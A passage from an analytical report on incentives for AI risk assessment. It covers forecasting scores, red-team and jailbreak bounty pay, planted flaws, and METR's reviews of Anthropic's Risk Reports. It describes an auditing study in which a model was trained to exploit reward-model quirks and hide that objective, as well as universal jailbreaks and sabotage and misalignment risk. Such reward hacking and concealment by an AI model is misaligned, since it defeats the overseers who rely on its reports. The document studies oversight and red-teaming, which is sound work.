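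The company also can't solve the problem by hiring more forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. These models could forecast hundreds of questions cheaply, but the company would still have to wait for hundreds of outcomes to score the forecasts.

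### Scoring nearer events instead

One way round the rarity of disasters is to score forecasts of events that happen sooner and more often. The tournament tried this with dozens of questions, such as how much developers would spend on training their largest AI models. Avital Morris explains, in a post written with the institute, that many of these questions were of little use because specialists and superforecasters often made the same short-run forecasts despite disagreeing widely about the long run. The outcomes therefore couldn't support one side over the other.

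A company can avoid this by choosing questions on which its assessors disagree. Suppose one assessor thinks a model is dangerous and another thinks it is safe. If both give the red team a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards, no one can tell from the result which of them is right. But if the worried assessor says 60% and the other says 10%, a successful attack favours the worried assessor by six to one. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should now give the worried assessor about an 86% chance of being right.

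Before the test, both assessors should also write down how each result would change their estimate of the larger danger. Morris describes a similar plan for future tournaments, in which opponents agree in advance which short-run results would change their minds. Otherwise the loser can decide afterwards that the red team's success didn't matter much.

An assessor who does well on this test could still misjudge the risk of catastrophe. They may be excellent at predicting whether safeguards will hold but poor at judging how many people would exploit a failure.

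### Warnings that prevent the disaster

A useful warning can hurt a forecaster's score. Suppose a board adds safeguards whenever an assessor puts the chance of a serious incident at 10% or more, and the safeguards cut that chance from 30% to 2%. The assessor then cannot give an accurate figure, because any report below 10% leaves the chance at 30% and any report of 10% or more lowers it to 2%.

An honest report of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.098. A report of 10%, the lowest figure that triggers the safeguards, has a much better expected score of 0.026. An assessor who cared only about the score would therefore report just enough danger to make the board act. After a few years, the honest assessor would have a record of predicted disasters that never happened, and might seem to over-warn habitually.

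The board should instead ask for the chance of an incident "if we release this model today as it stands", and score the answer only if that release happens. A forecast that merely assumes a release can mix the effect of releasing the model with what the decision to release it suggests about its safety. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with mask mandates. A forecaster may expect more deaths in places with a mandate, even if they believe masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. Similarly, an assessor may expect few incidents "if the company releases the model" because the company would release it only after good test results.

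Scoring only the option that the company chooses creates another incentive to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager choosing between two software developers, A and B. The manager runs a market on whether each would finish a project on time and will hire whoever has the better odds. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the figure for B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

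The expert can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A. An honest report leaves B ahead, so the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also lowers B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert gets paid for correcting A's figure.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can remove this incentive from a market if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result, showing that experts have a strict incentive to give their true beliefs about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts.

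The decision-maker then divides each score by the probability of the option chosen. If the manager hires the apparently worse developer 5% of the time, forecasts about that developer are scored only one time in 20 but count 20 times as much. These two effects cancel, so an expert can't expect to gain by steering the choice. The most the decision-maker might have to pay rises as the random choice becomes rarer, and grows without limit as its chance approaches zero.

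For a dangerous model, this would mean sometimes releasing it by lottery against the assessors' advice to keep their forecasts honest, which no board should do. A lottery could be reasonable where every option is acceptable, such as when choosing which of two monitoring systems to use for the next month. Even there, Chen and colleagues assume that experts have no stake in the decision beyond their scores, which isn't true of an assessor who wants a launch to go ahead or holds shares in the company.

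### When nobody is left to pay

Forecasters also can't collect a prize after extinction. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *r* of extinction and receives 1 − *r*² dollars if humanity survives and nothing otherwise. The forecaster then earns most by reporting zero, whatever they believe. A company's risk assessors can face a similar incentive if a smaller disaster would bankrupt the company before it paid them.

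The long delay could also encourage exaggeration. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The researchers think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of embarrassment is remote. It also fits people who sincerely believe AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable, and the two explanations are hard to separate using the tournament's data.

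The organisers addressed this problem with reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. In its simplest form, an organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the others to research the question and answer honestly has good reason to do the same, because their own best estimate is also their best guess at that median.

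Karger, Monrad and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly offered each participant a prize for matching the real outcomes, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lot. The median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively, on a standardised scale where lower is better. Rewarding participants for matching the superforecasters therefore made their forecasts about as accurate as rewarding them for matching reality. Scoring against reality did slightly better on a second measure, which also used participants' ranges of uncertainty.

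That is encouraging for questions that have no known answer, but these participants had nothing to gain from a particular oil price. Reciprocal scoring would be much less reliable at an AI company. If all the assessors expect one another to report the low figure that management wants, each will earn the most by reporting that figure too. The researchers recognise this danger, and their theory excludes it by assuming that at least one forecaster always makes the effort and that the others know this.

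An assessor with unique information has another reason to hide it. Suppose one assessor finds an alarming transcript, and each assessor in the other group has a 10% chance of finding it independently. The chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% if the group has 50 people, as in the researchers' example, but 81% if it has two, so the assessor should expect the small group's median not to reflect the transcript and will score better by ignoring it.

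Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI specialists, only five people, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for AI specialists as a whole. Superforecasters scored better than specialists because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting specialists. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. A high score may therefore partly measure how well someone knows the other participants.

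The questions might be more useful without a prize. A board could privately ask each assessor what they believe and what they expect their colleagues to report. If most put the risk at 10% but expect the others to report 2%, assessors are probably understating the risk in their reports.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Economists have designed other ways to pay people for answers that nobody can check. One of them, peer prediction, pays people according to how well their answers predict a colleague's. The simplest version pays two people for agreeing, but Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen showed in 2014 that this draws out only what both people know and know that the other knows. An assessor paid this way would have no reason to mention the alarming transcript.

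In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed a cleverer method, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. People earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted, and they also earn something for accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of assessors call a model dangerous when the group had predicted 15%. Those who answered "dangerous" earn the natural logarithm of 30 ÷ 15, or 0.69. Those who answered "safe" get −0.19, because 70% gave that answer when the group had predicted 85%.

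This method can reward an unpopular view. People who privately think the model is dangerous have some reason to think others noticed the same signs, so they expect "dangerous" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. Prelec assumes, among other things, a large group whose members would agree if they had the same information. Under his assumptions, each person does best by answering truthfully if the others do. Karger, Monrad and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

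Two or three assessors are too few for this. A company could try it on several hundred engineers with a question such as "Did the tests for this model get enough time?" The bonus would have to outweigh whatever they might lose by answering honestly, so the survey should be anonymous and someone outside the company should make the payments.

Even a perfect truth serum reveals only what people believe, and they can be sincerely wrong, as some of NASA's managers probably were.

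### Which claims a record can discipline

A track record is useful when claims resolve often, quickly and regardless of what the company decides. Only some claims in an AI risk assessment meet those conditions.

| Claim | What a record can establish |
|---|---|
| The next model will cross the warning line on a test | Whether an assessor's forecasts are calibrated, after several dozen similar tests |
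| Monitoring will catch a particular kind of misuse | The catch rate, if the company plants enough test cases |
| The red team will get past the safeguards within ten days | Whether assessors are too confident in the safeguards, though perhaps only after several models |
| A capable group will try to use the model for a weapon this year | Very little, because attempts are rare and often secret |
| A model that the company withheld would have caused serious harm | Nothing directly, because nobody will see what would have happened |
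| The model will contribute to a catastrophe | Almost nothing within an assessor's career |

In the earlier three-step estimate of the risk from a weapon, laboratory trials can test assessors' judgement of the model's abilities, and repeated attacks can test their judgement of the safeguards. No such test exists for their estimate of the chance that a capable group seeks the model's help, so the assessor should have to justify that figure in writing, and the board should have someone with no stake in the launch argue against the justification.

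## Bounties and planted flaws: paying red teams to find problems

A red team learns within days or weeks whether it can get past a model's safeguards, much sooner than someone who forecasts catastrophes learns whether the forecast was right. But a red team's failure is hard to interpret, because the model may be very safe or the team may not have tried very hard. The way a company pays its testers affects how hard they look for flaws and which ones they report.

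### Four ways to pay a tester

A salary gives testers no reason to exaggerate, but it is likely to result in too little effort. It pays the same for a week of hard work as for an idle one, and if neither turns up a flaw, the manager can't tell them apart.

A fee per finding rewards effort, but it also gives testers a reason to split one flaw into three reports or describe a minor problem as a grave one. Testers can also earn more by delaying a report. Suppose a tester has found a flaw worth $25,000 today and expects the reward to double in three months. Waiting pays more on average if there is more than a 50% chance that, in the meantime, nobody else will report the flaw and the company won't fix it. While the tester waits, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it.

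A prize for the first success makes holding back a flaw risky, because a rival may claim the prize while the tester waits. But a second flaw earns nothing, so testers stop after the first. The low odds of winning also discourage testers. If 100 equally good people compete for $25,000, each can expect at most $250 on average, which buys very little of a specialist's time.

The worst arrangement is probably to let the product team decide the testers' bonuses, since its launch will be delayed if they find serious problems. The other schemes distort how people search or how they describe what they find, but this one gives testers a reason to keep quiet about a serious flaw, and they may already be reluctant to embarrass a colleague. Bank risk officers had the same problem when the business they oversaw could influence their pay.

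### Safety bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

When OpenAI began paying outsiders for security flaws in 2023, it excluded problems with its models' safety. It said these were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since found one kind of safety problem discrete enough to pay for, the universal jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to answer many questions that its safeguards should block. The companies write a short list of dangerous questions, mostly about biology, and reward people who get the model to answer all of them.

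| Programme | Main reward | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 prototype | Up to $15,000 | 183 active | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, $10,000 for the first person to pass with several jailbreaks | 339 | Four teams passed |
| Anthropic, ongoing since May 2025 | Up to $45,000 per universal jailbreak, less for partial ones | Over 100 active a month | Some jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the model less capable |
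| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, $10,000 for the first team to pass with several prompts | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI, ongoing since July 2026 | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Not published | Not published |

Anthropic's bounties test its classifiers, separate AI programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first trial, in which participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months. The public challenge of February 2025 lasted a week. Anthropic advertised two prizes totaling $30,000, but HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that Anthropic paid $55,000 to four teams, so it evidently rewarded more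 than the first successes. Only one team had a fully universal jailbreak. Participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model, so the payments came to about 18 cents per exchange.

Anthropic then moved away from prizes for coming first. According to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), it ran a short invitation-only bounty on classifiers it had not yet released, with rewards of up to $25,000, and transferred the participants to a permanent programme in May 2025. The permanent programme uses eight questions and pays on a sliding scale, so a tester who partly succeeds still earns something. Anthropic says this encourages people to take part.

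By February 2026 Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks found through the bounty and other outside testing, though the repairs had taken longer than it hoped. Bounties reward people for finding flaws, but the company still needs a separate incentive to fix them quickly.

OpenAI has published much less about its results. It ran its first biology bounty on the ChatGPT agent in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five and no longer advertised a fixed prize for succeeding with several prompts, though smaller awards remained possible. The company's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 explains the bounty's purpose but not its outcome, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said since whether anyone succeeded. Outsiders would learn little even from an announcement that nobody had won without knowing how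 many people took part or how many hours they spent.

In July 2026, OpenAI made the biology bounty permanent and private and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The increase also covered GPT-5.5, whose bounty had opened in April, so a tester who withheld a jailbreak for that model until July could have earned twice as much, though there is no sign that anyone did. OpenAI handled a later increase in its separate security bounty better. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company topped up awards from the previous 30 days to match the new rates. Testers who expect such top-ups have less reason to withhold a finding.

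Both companies require participants in these biology programmes to sign confidentiality agreements. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic alone decides what a finding is worth, and testers need its permission to disclose even a jailbreak it has fixed. Secrecy is reasonable here, since a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But it means a tester who thinks the company has played down a finding can't appeal to anyone. An external reviewer who could read every submission and the company's grade for it would solve much of this problem without publishing anything dangerous.

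Bounty programs also compete with other buyers for testers' findings. Anthropic acknowledges that its bounty will be less effective if a universal jailbreak is worth more to another buyer, and it monitors black markets for signs of this. Legitimate contests compete for testers' time too. The security company Gray Swan opened one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

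A fee per finding also becomes less attractive to testers as safeguards improve. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes more than 1,700 hours of testing on a newer system, in which testers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk flaw. Even the maximum bounty of $45,000 would have paid about $26 an hour, and this flaw would presumably have earned less because it was not a universal jailbreak. Skilled testers may therefore leave when only the hardest flaws remain, and the company could mistake the resulting drop in reports for evidence that the system is safe.

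### The bounty as a yardstick

Nobody knows how many flaws a model has, so a company can't tell from the count alone whether an internal red team that found six has done well. But it can compare the team with other people who attacked the same system. Anthropic's safety roadmap, for example, set a goal of red-teaming that "outperforms the collective contributions from the hundreds of participants in our bug bounty". The comparison is useful because the outsiders' pay depends on finding flaws, and they have no colleagues at the company to protect. If they find something the internal team missed, the team's managers have a specific failure to explain.

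On 19 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the goal more than two months early with an automated system. Anthropic compared the system with bounties that had run from April to September, using the same eight questions on three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

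This result is impressive, and comparing the system with the best submission each time sets a high standard. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the findings itself, covered only eight questions on one subject, and had not yet published a detailed account. An automated system has no career at stake, but staff still choose how long to run it and which results to pass on.

A company could also make its automated system look better by weakening the bounty it is compared with, since the company decides how much to pay outsiders and how many to admit. It should publish the number of participants, their hours and their payouts alongside any comparison. Anthropic removed the goal from its roadmap after meeting it. Closing the bounty as well would be a mistake, because the next automated system will need to be compared with it.

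### The flood of reports at curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws in it, and by early 2026 it had spent over $100,000 on 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years more than 15% of reports were real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people used AI models to write long, convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, stopped the bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send false reports.

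The burden fell on the people who had to read the reports. Stenberg had written in 2025 that each report took up three or four people for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour each on a report, finding one real flaw takes about 20 hours of reading when 15% of reports are real and 60 hours when 5% are.

People sent worthless reports because they took almost no effort to produce. Suppose a report takes $5 worth of effort to produce with AI and a confirmed flaw earns $1,000. Sending the report is profitable on average if it has more than a 0.5% chance of being right. If the sender also had to put down a $50 deposit and lost it when the report was wrong, that chance would have to exceed about 5.2%.

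By April 2026 Stenberg was describing a different problem. There was less rubbish, but he was getting a flood of reports, many of them very good. Better AI models probably explain much of this change, so ending the bounty can't explain all of it. Good reports take time to read too, so a company that pays for findings needs enough staff to check them.

The AI companies' biology bounties have some protection against worthless reports. The companies select the participants, and Anthropic uses automated grading to check whether the model gave informative answers, so bad reports are easy to reject. The broader safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened to the public in March 2026 relies on stricter rules. For example, someone who reports that hostile text can hijack a user's AI agent must show that the attack works at least half the time. Problems outside the listed categories may qualify if they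 lead directly to harm and OpenAI could take specific steps to fix them. These rules filter out worthless reports, but they would probably also have excluded the testers' feeling in April 2025 that GPT-4o was "slightly off".

### Planted flaws

A company can avoid some of these problems by planting a flaw in the material under test, recording it, and checking whether the testers report it. Because the company already knows about the flaw, it can reward detection within days instead of waiting for a disaster to show which testers were careful.

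Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. There is good reason to think the practice keeps screeners alert. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Someone who reads thousands of harmless transcripts of a model's behaviour is in much the same position as the volunteers who rarely saw a tool.

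*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of whether people could find a much subtler flaw. One team gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the programs that score models in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. The team first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong. It then trained the model to exploit most of the quirks, but held some back. The model also exploited those, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Finally, the team trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

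Four other teams had three days to find the hidden objective, and three succeeded. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the team that failed could only use the model as a customer would. Because only one team had such limited access, the experiment can't show whether it failed for that reason or because of bad luck. Still, a company shouldn't penalize testers for missing a flaw that their access gave them little chance of finding.

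Anthropic later gave the exercise to AI agents. In July 2025 it reported that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A planted flaw can therefore also test an automated red team, which might otherwise report finding nothing without anyone knowing whether it had missed something. But training models with planted flaws takes work. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had used deliberately flawed models to test its arguments about alignment, though less extensively than it had intended.

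Flaws that are easier to plant would suit much of a risk assessor's work. The company could weaken a safeguard on one topic, switch off part of the monitoring in a test environment, or slip ten alarming transcripts into a batch of 2,000.

### A worked pay scheme

Suppose an AI company pays its red-teamers $200,000 a year and tests four models a year (all numbers here are invented). Before each test, someone plants five flaws in the model. The company pays $3,000 for each planted flaw a tester finds and $1,000 for each new flaw that a reviewer confirms, and deducts $500 for each false alarm. The testers' pay does not depend on whether or when the model launches.

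| Tester | Planted flaws found | New flaws confirmed | False alarms | Bonus for the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works thoroughly | 4 | 3 | 2 | $14,000 |
| Does very little | 1 | 0 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Reports everything | 2 | 1 | 30 | −$8,000 |

The tester who reports everything gets no bonus but keeps the full salary. The company carries the $8,000 forward to the next round, because otherwise a tester whose bonus had already fallen to zero could send more false alarms without penalty.

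Planted flaws earn a larger reward than new ones because the company already knows exactly what they are, so testers can't exaggerate them or split one into several. A large reward for new flaws would encourage both, and might tempt an engineer to leave a flaw for a friend to find. New flaws are what the company most needs to know about, but paying less for them does little harm as long as testers can't tell the two kinds apart, because they then have to search for both. If the planted flaws are easy to recognise, testers will collect the $3,000 payments and neglect the new ones.

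The deduction determines how sure a tester has to be before reporting. If a real flaw is equally likely to be planted or new, reporting one earns $2,000 on average, so it pays to report anything with more than a 20% chance of being real. That threshold is much too high for a possible catastrophe. Testers should therefore also be able to file a concern, such as a feeling that a model is "slightly off", with a probability attached and no bonus or deduction.

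Planted flaws also make it risky to hide a discovery, because the tester can't tell whether the company already knows about the flaw. Suppose half the serious flaws that testers come across are planted, and reviewers who read the test logs catch 60% of the cases where a tester triggered a planted flaw and didn't report it. A tester who hides a serious flaw then has a 30% chance of being exposed. With the same penalty as in the earlier payoff example, this would be enough, since a back-check there needed a 19.4% chance of catching an assessor who put the danger at 1%.

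The planted flaws should go into a copy of the model, never the version that the company will release, and a reviewer should check that any new flaw the testers find also exists in the original. Neither the builders nor the testers' manager should choose the planted flaws or know what they are. The builders also shouldn't decide which new flaws count as confirmed, since they could dismiss an awkward finding and cost the tester $500. A small group that answers to the board could choose the planted flaws and judge the new ones, and could give an external reviewer a sealed list of the planted flaws before testing starts.

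The board can also use the results to estimate how many real flaws the testers missed, as software engineers have done since the 1970s. If testers find 16 of the 20 flaws planted over a year, they are catching about 80%. If they also confirm 12 real flaws, there were probably about 15, and three remain. The estimate is too low if real flaws are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely because the planters can only plant the kinds of flaw they have thought of.

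## Anthropic's Risk Reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which its staff judge how likely the company's models are to contribute to a catastrophe. METR has read non-public versions of several of these assessments and published its objections. Outsiders can therefore compare the assessments with METR's better-informed view of them, and in one case can compare the public wording with the private wording. After the shuttle accidents, outsiders could make that kind of comparison only because of official inquiries.

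### From the experts' draft to the board

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, staff experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then criticise the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. They send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the board.

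Sending the criticism along with the report is a strength. Before the Challenger launch, the most senior officials never heard the engineers' objection. Anthropic's directors should receive the original criticism, as long as nobody summarises it first. But they receive it only after the two executives have approved the report. The board and the trust have to give their own approval only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

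The policy also commits Anthropic to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds. This helps with the problem that OpenAI's testers and Thiokol's engineers faced, because an assessor who looks for danger is doing what the policy requires. However, the policy doesn't assign this work to anyone in particular. Anthropic could appoint one assessor for each report to write the best argument that the models are dangerous, and send it to the board unedited.

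People at every step have some opportunity to shade the report.

| Step | How someone could shade the report | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write the draft | Choose an easy test or a vague word | Colleagues' criticism, or a back-check of the raw results |
| Colleagues criticise it | Hold back to stay on good terms or protect the value of their shares | An outside reviewer who finds a flaw they should have seen |
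| The two executives approve it | Conclude that a model is just short of a threshold, or ask for softer wording | Earlier drafts, and the criticism that goes to the board |
| The company redacts the public version | Remove evidence that weakens the conclusion | Employees and reviewers who have read the full text |
| An external reviewer comments | Attack the reasoning but spare the conclusion, to keep access | A second reviewer with the same access |

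At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to get it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. If each of the 200 had a 1% chance of objecting to a misleading public version, and they decided independently, there would be an 87% chance of at least one objection. But their decisions would be far from independent, because they work for the same company, many probably own shares in it, and each can assume that someone better informed will object. Anthropic also has a channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but a Risk Report can mislead readers without breaching the policy.

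### When an outsider must check

Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review, but its policy requires one only if its models have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusion. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the second condition holds. The first depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its models, so an internal assessor's answer about automated AI research helps decide whether an outsider has to check the assessor's other answers.

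The trust can also request a review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. METR reviewed two parts of that report anyway.

Under Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules, the reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and everyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Anthropic picks the reviewer, but it must consult the board and get the trust's approval.

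In a full review, the reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic may withhold from the reviewer only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer must also say whether the public redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything that matters to a disagreement. The standard is demanding, but the review comes too late to influence the executives' decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

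### Three reports in ten months

Anthropic started with a pilot in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and another by METR. Publishing an internal review under the reviewers' names puts their reputations outside the company at stake, which an anonymous review would not do.

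Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first full report under the new policy, came out in February 2026. It covered four dangers and rated each in words.

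| Danger | February 2026 rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research so fast that it upsets the balance of power or creates new dangers | Very low |
| A model helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| A model helps people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

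The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated some risks higher than the February edition had. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused summary, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, which it had called sabotage in February, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. It also raised the rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

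This was probably an honest mistake. Anthropic hadn't yet noticed the gap, and its assessors assumed the classifiers were working when they rated the danger. The test accounts suggested earlier for checking reviewers would help here too. If staff used them to send a few dangerous requests through every product each week, they would probably find such a gap within weeks.

Mowshowitz lists other embarrassing disclosures in the August report. Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and it had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored and unrestricted. A company that slanted every report in its own favour would be unlikely to volunteer these. But the higher ratings had little consequence for Anthropic, because a "low" rating doesn't require it to do anything more than a "very low" one.

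The ratings are also imprecise, so two assessors could agree on them and still disagree about the size of the risk. For example, in its case on misalignment, Anthropic argues that a severe and pervasive problem it doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and that its precautions are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if there is one. An assessor who takes those phrases to mean 1% and 75% would put the remaining risk at 0.25%, while one who takes them to mean 5% and 60% would put it at 2%, eight times as high.

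### May 2026: a survey of 16 people

METR examined how Anthropic reached its "very low" rating for automated research. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report, was passing most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

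METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five of the 16 had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that it counted this person as a "no" because the employee "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 said "unlikely" and one gave no direct answer.

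Contacting only those five was probably a bigger problem than the missing answer. Suppose two people who think the model meets the threshold tick "unlikely" by mistake, and two others make the opposite mistake. If the company contacts only those who ticked "likely", it corrects only the second pair of errors, and the final count understates the concern by two people even though everyone was honest. Anthropic could have avoided this by also contacting a few of those who answered "unlikely".

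The survey had other weaknesses. The lowest probability option was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 0.1%. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the key question sat under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. A survey worded this way also falls well short of investigating the case for risk.

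METR considered the small sample a minor issue, but it limits what the survey could establish. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them.

METR also had a more basic objection to Anthropic's argument that the model could not fully automate research. AI might speed up progress dramatically without doing so. For example, models could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction.

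METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field. Those months of use support the conclusion but not the decision to release the model, because they came after the release. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

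METR published two versions of the review. The original listed the missing answer as a significant issue, while the updated version left it out because METR expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR (2026) had done the same in March with a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic revised during the review. Publishing both versions is good practice because it lets readers see what the criticism changed. If a company quietly fixes the problems before the review is published, readers get too favourable an impression of the company's assessors.

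METR's review was slow, taking about nine weeks from its formal start on 6 March to publication on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

### October 2026: low risk because the models were limited

METR next reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

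Anthropic can't carry this conclusion over to its next model. Safeguards that keep the risk low may also work on a somewhat more capable model, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to do much harm weakens with every improvement.

The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the reader's estimate only to about 16%. If the methods missed a high risk only 10% of the time, the same rating would reduce it to less than 3%. So even an honest assessor can offer little reassurance if their methods are weak.

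Anthropic withheld from the public report some examples that led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In this respect, the redactions made the public report more reassuring than the private one, whatever Anthropic's reasons were.

### November 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

The following month METR examined the pace of Anthropic's research. The pace matters because one way to cross the threshold for automated AI research is for AI progress to double in speed, provided that automation plausibly caused much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

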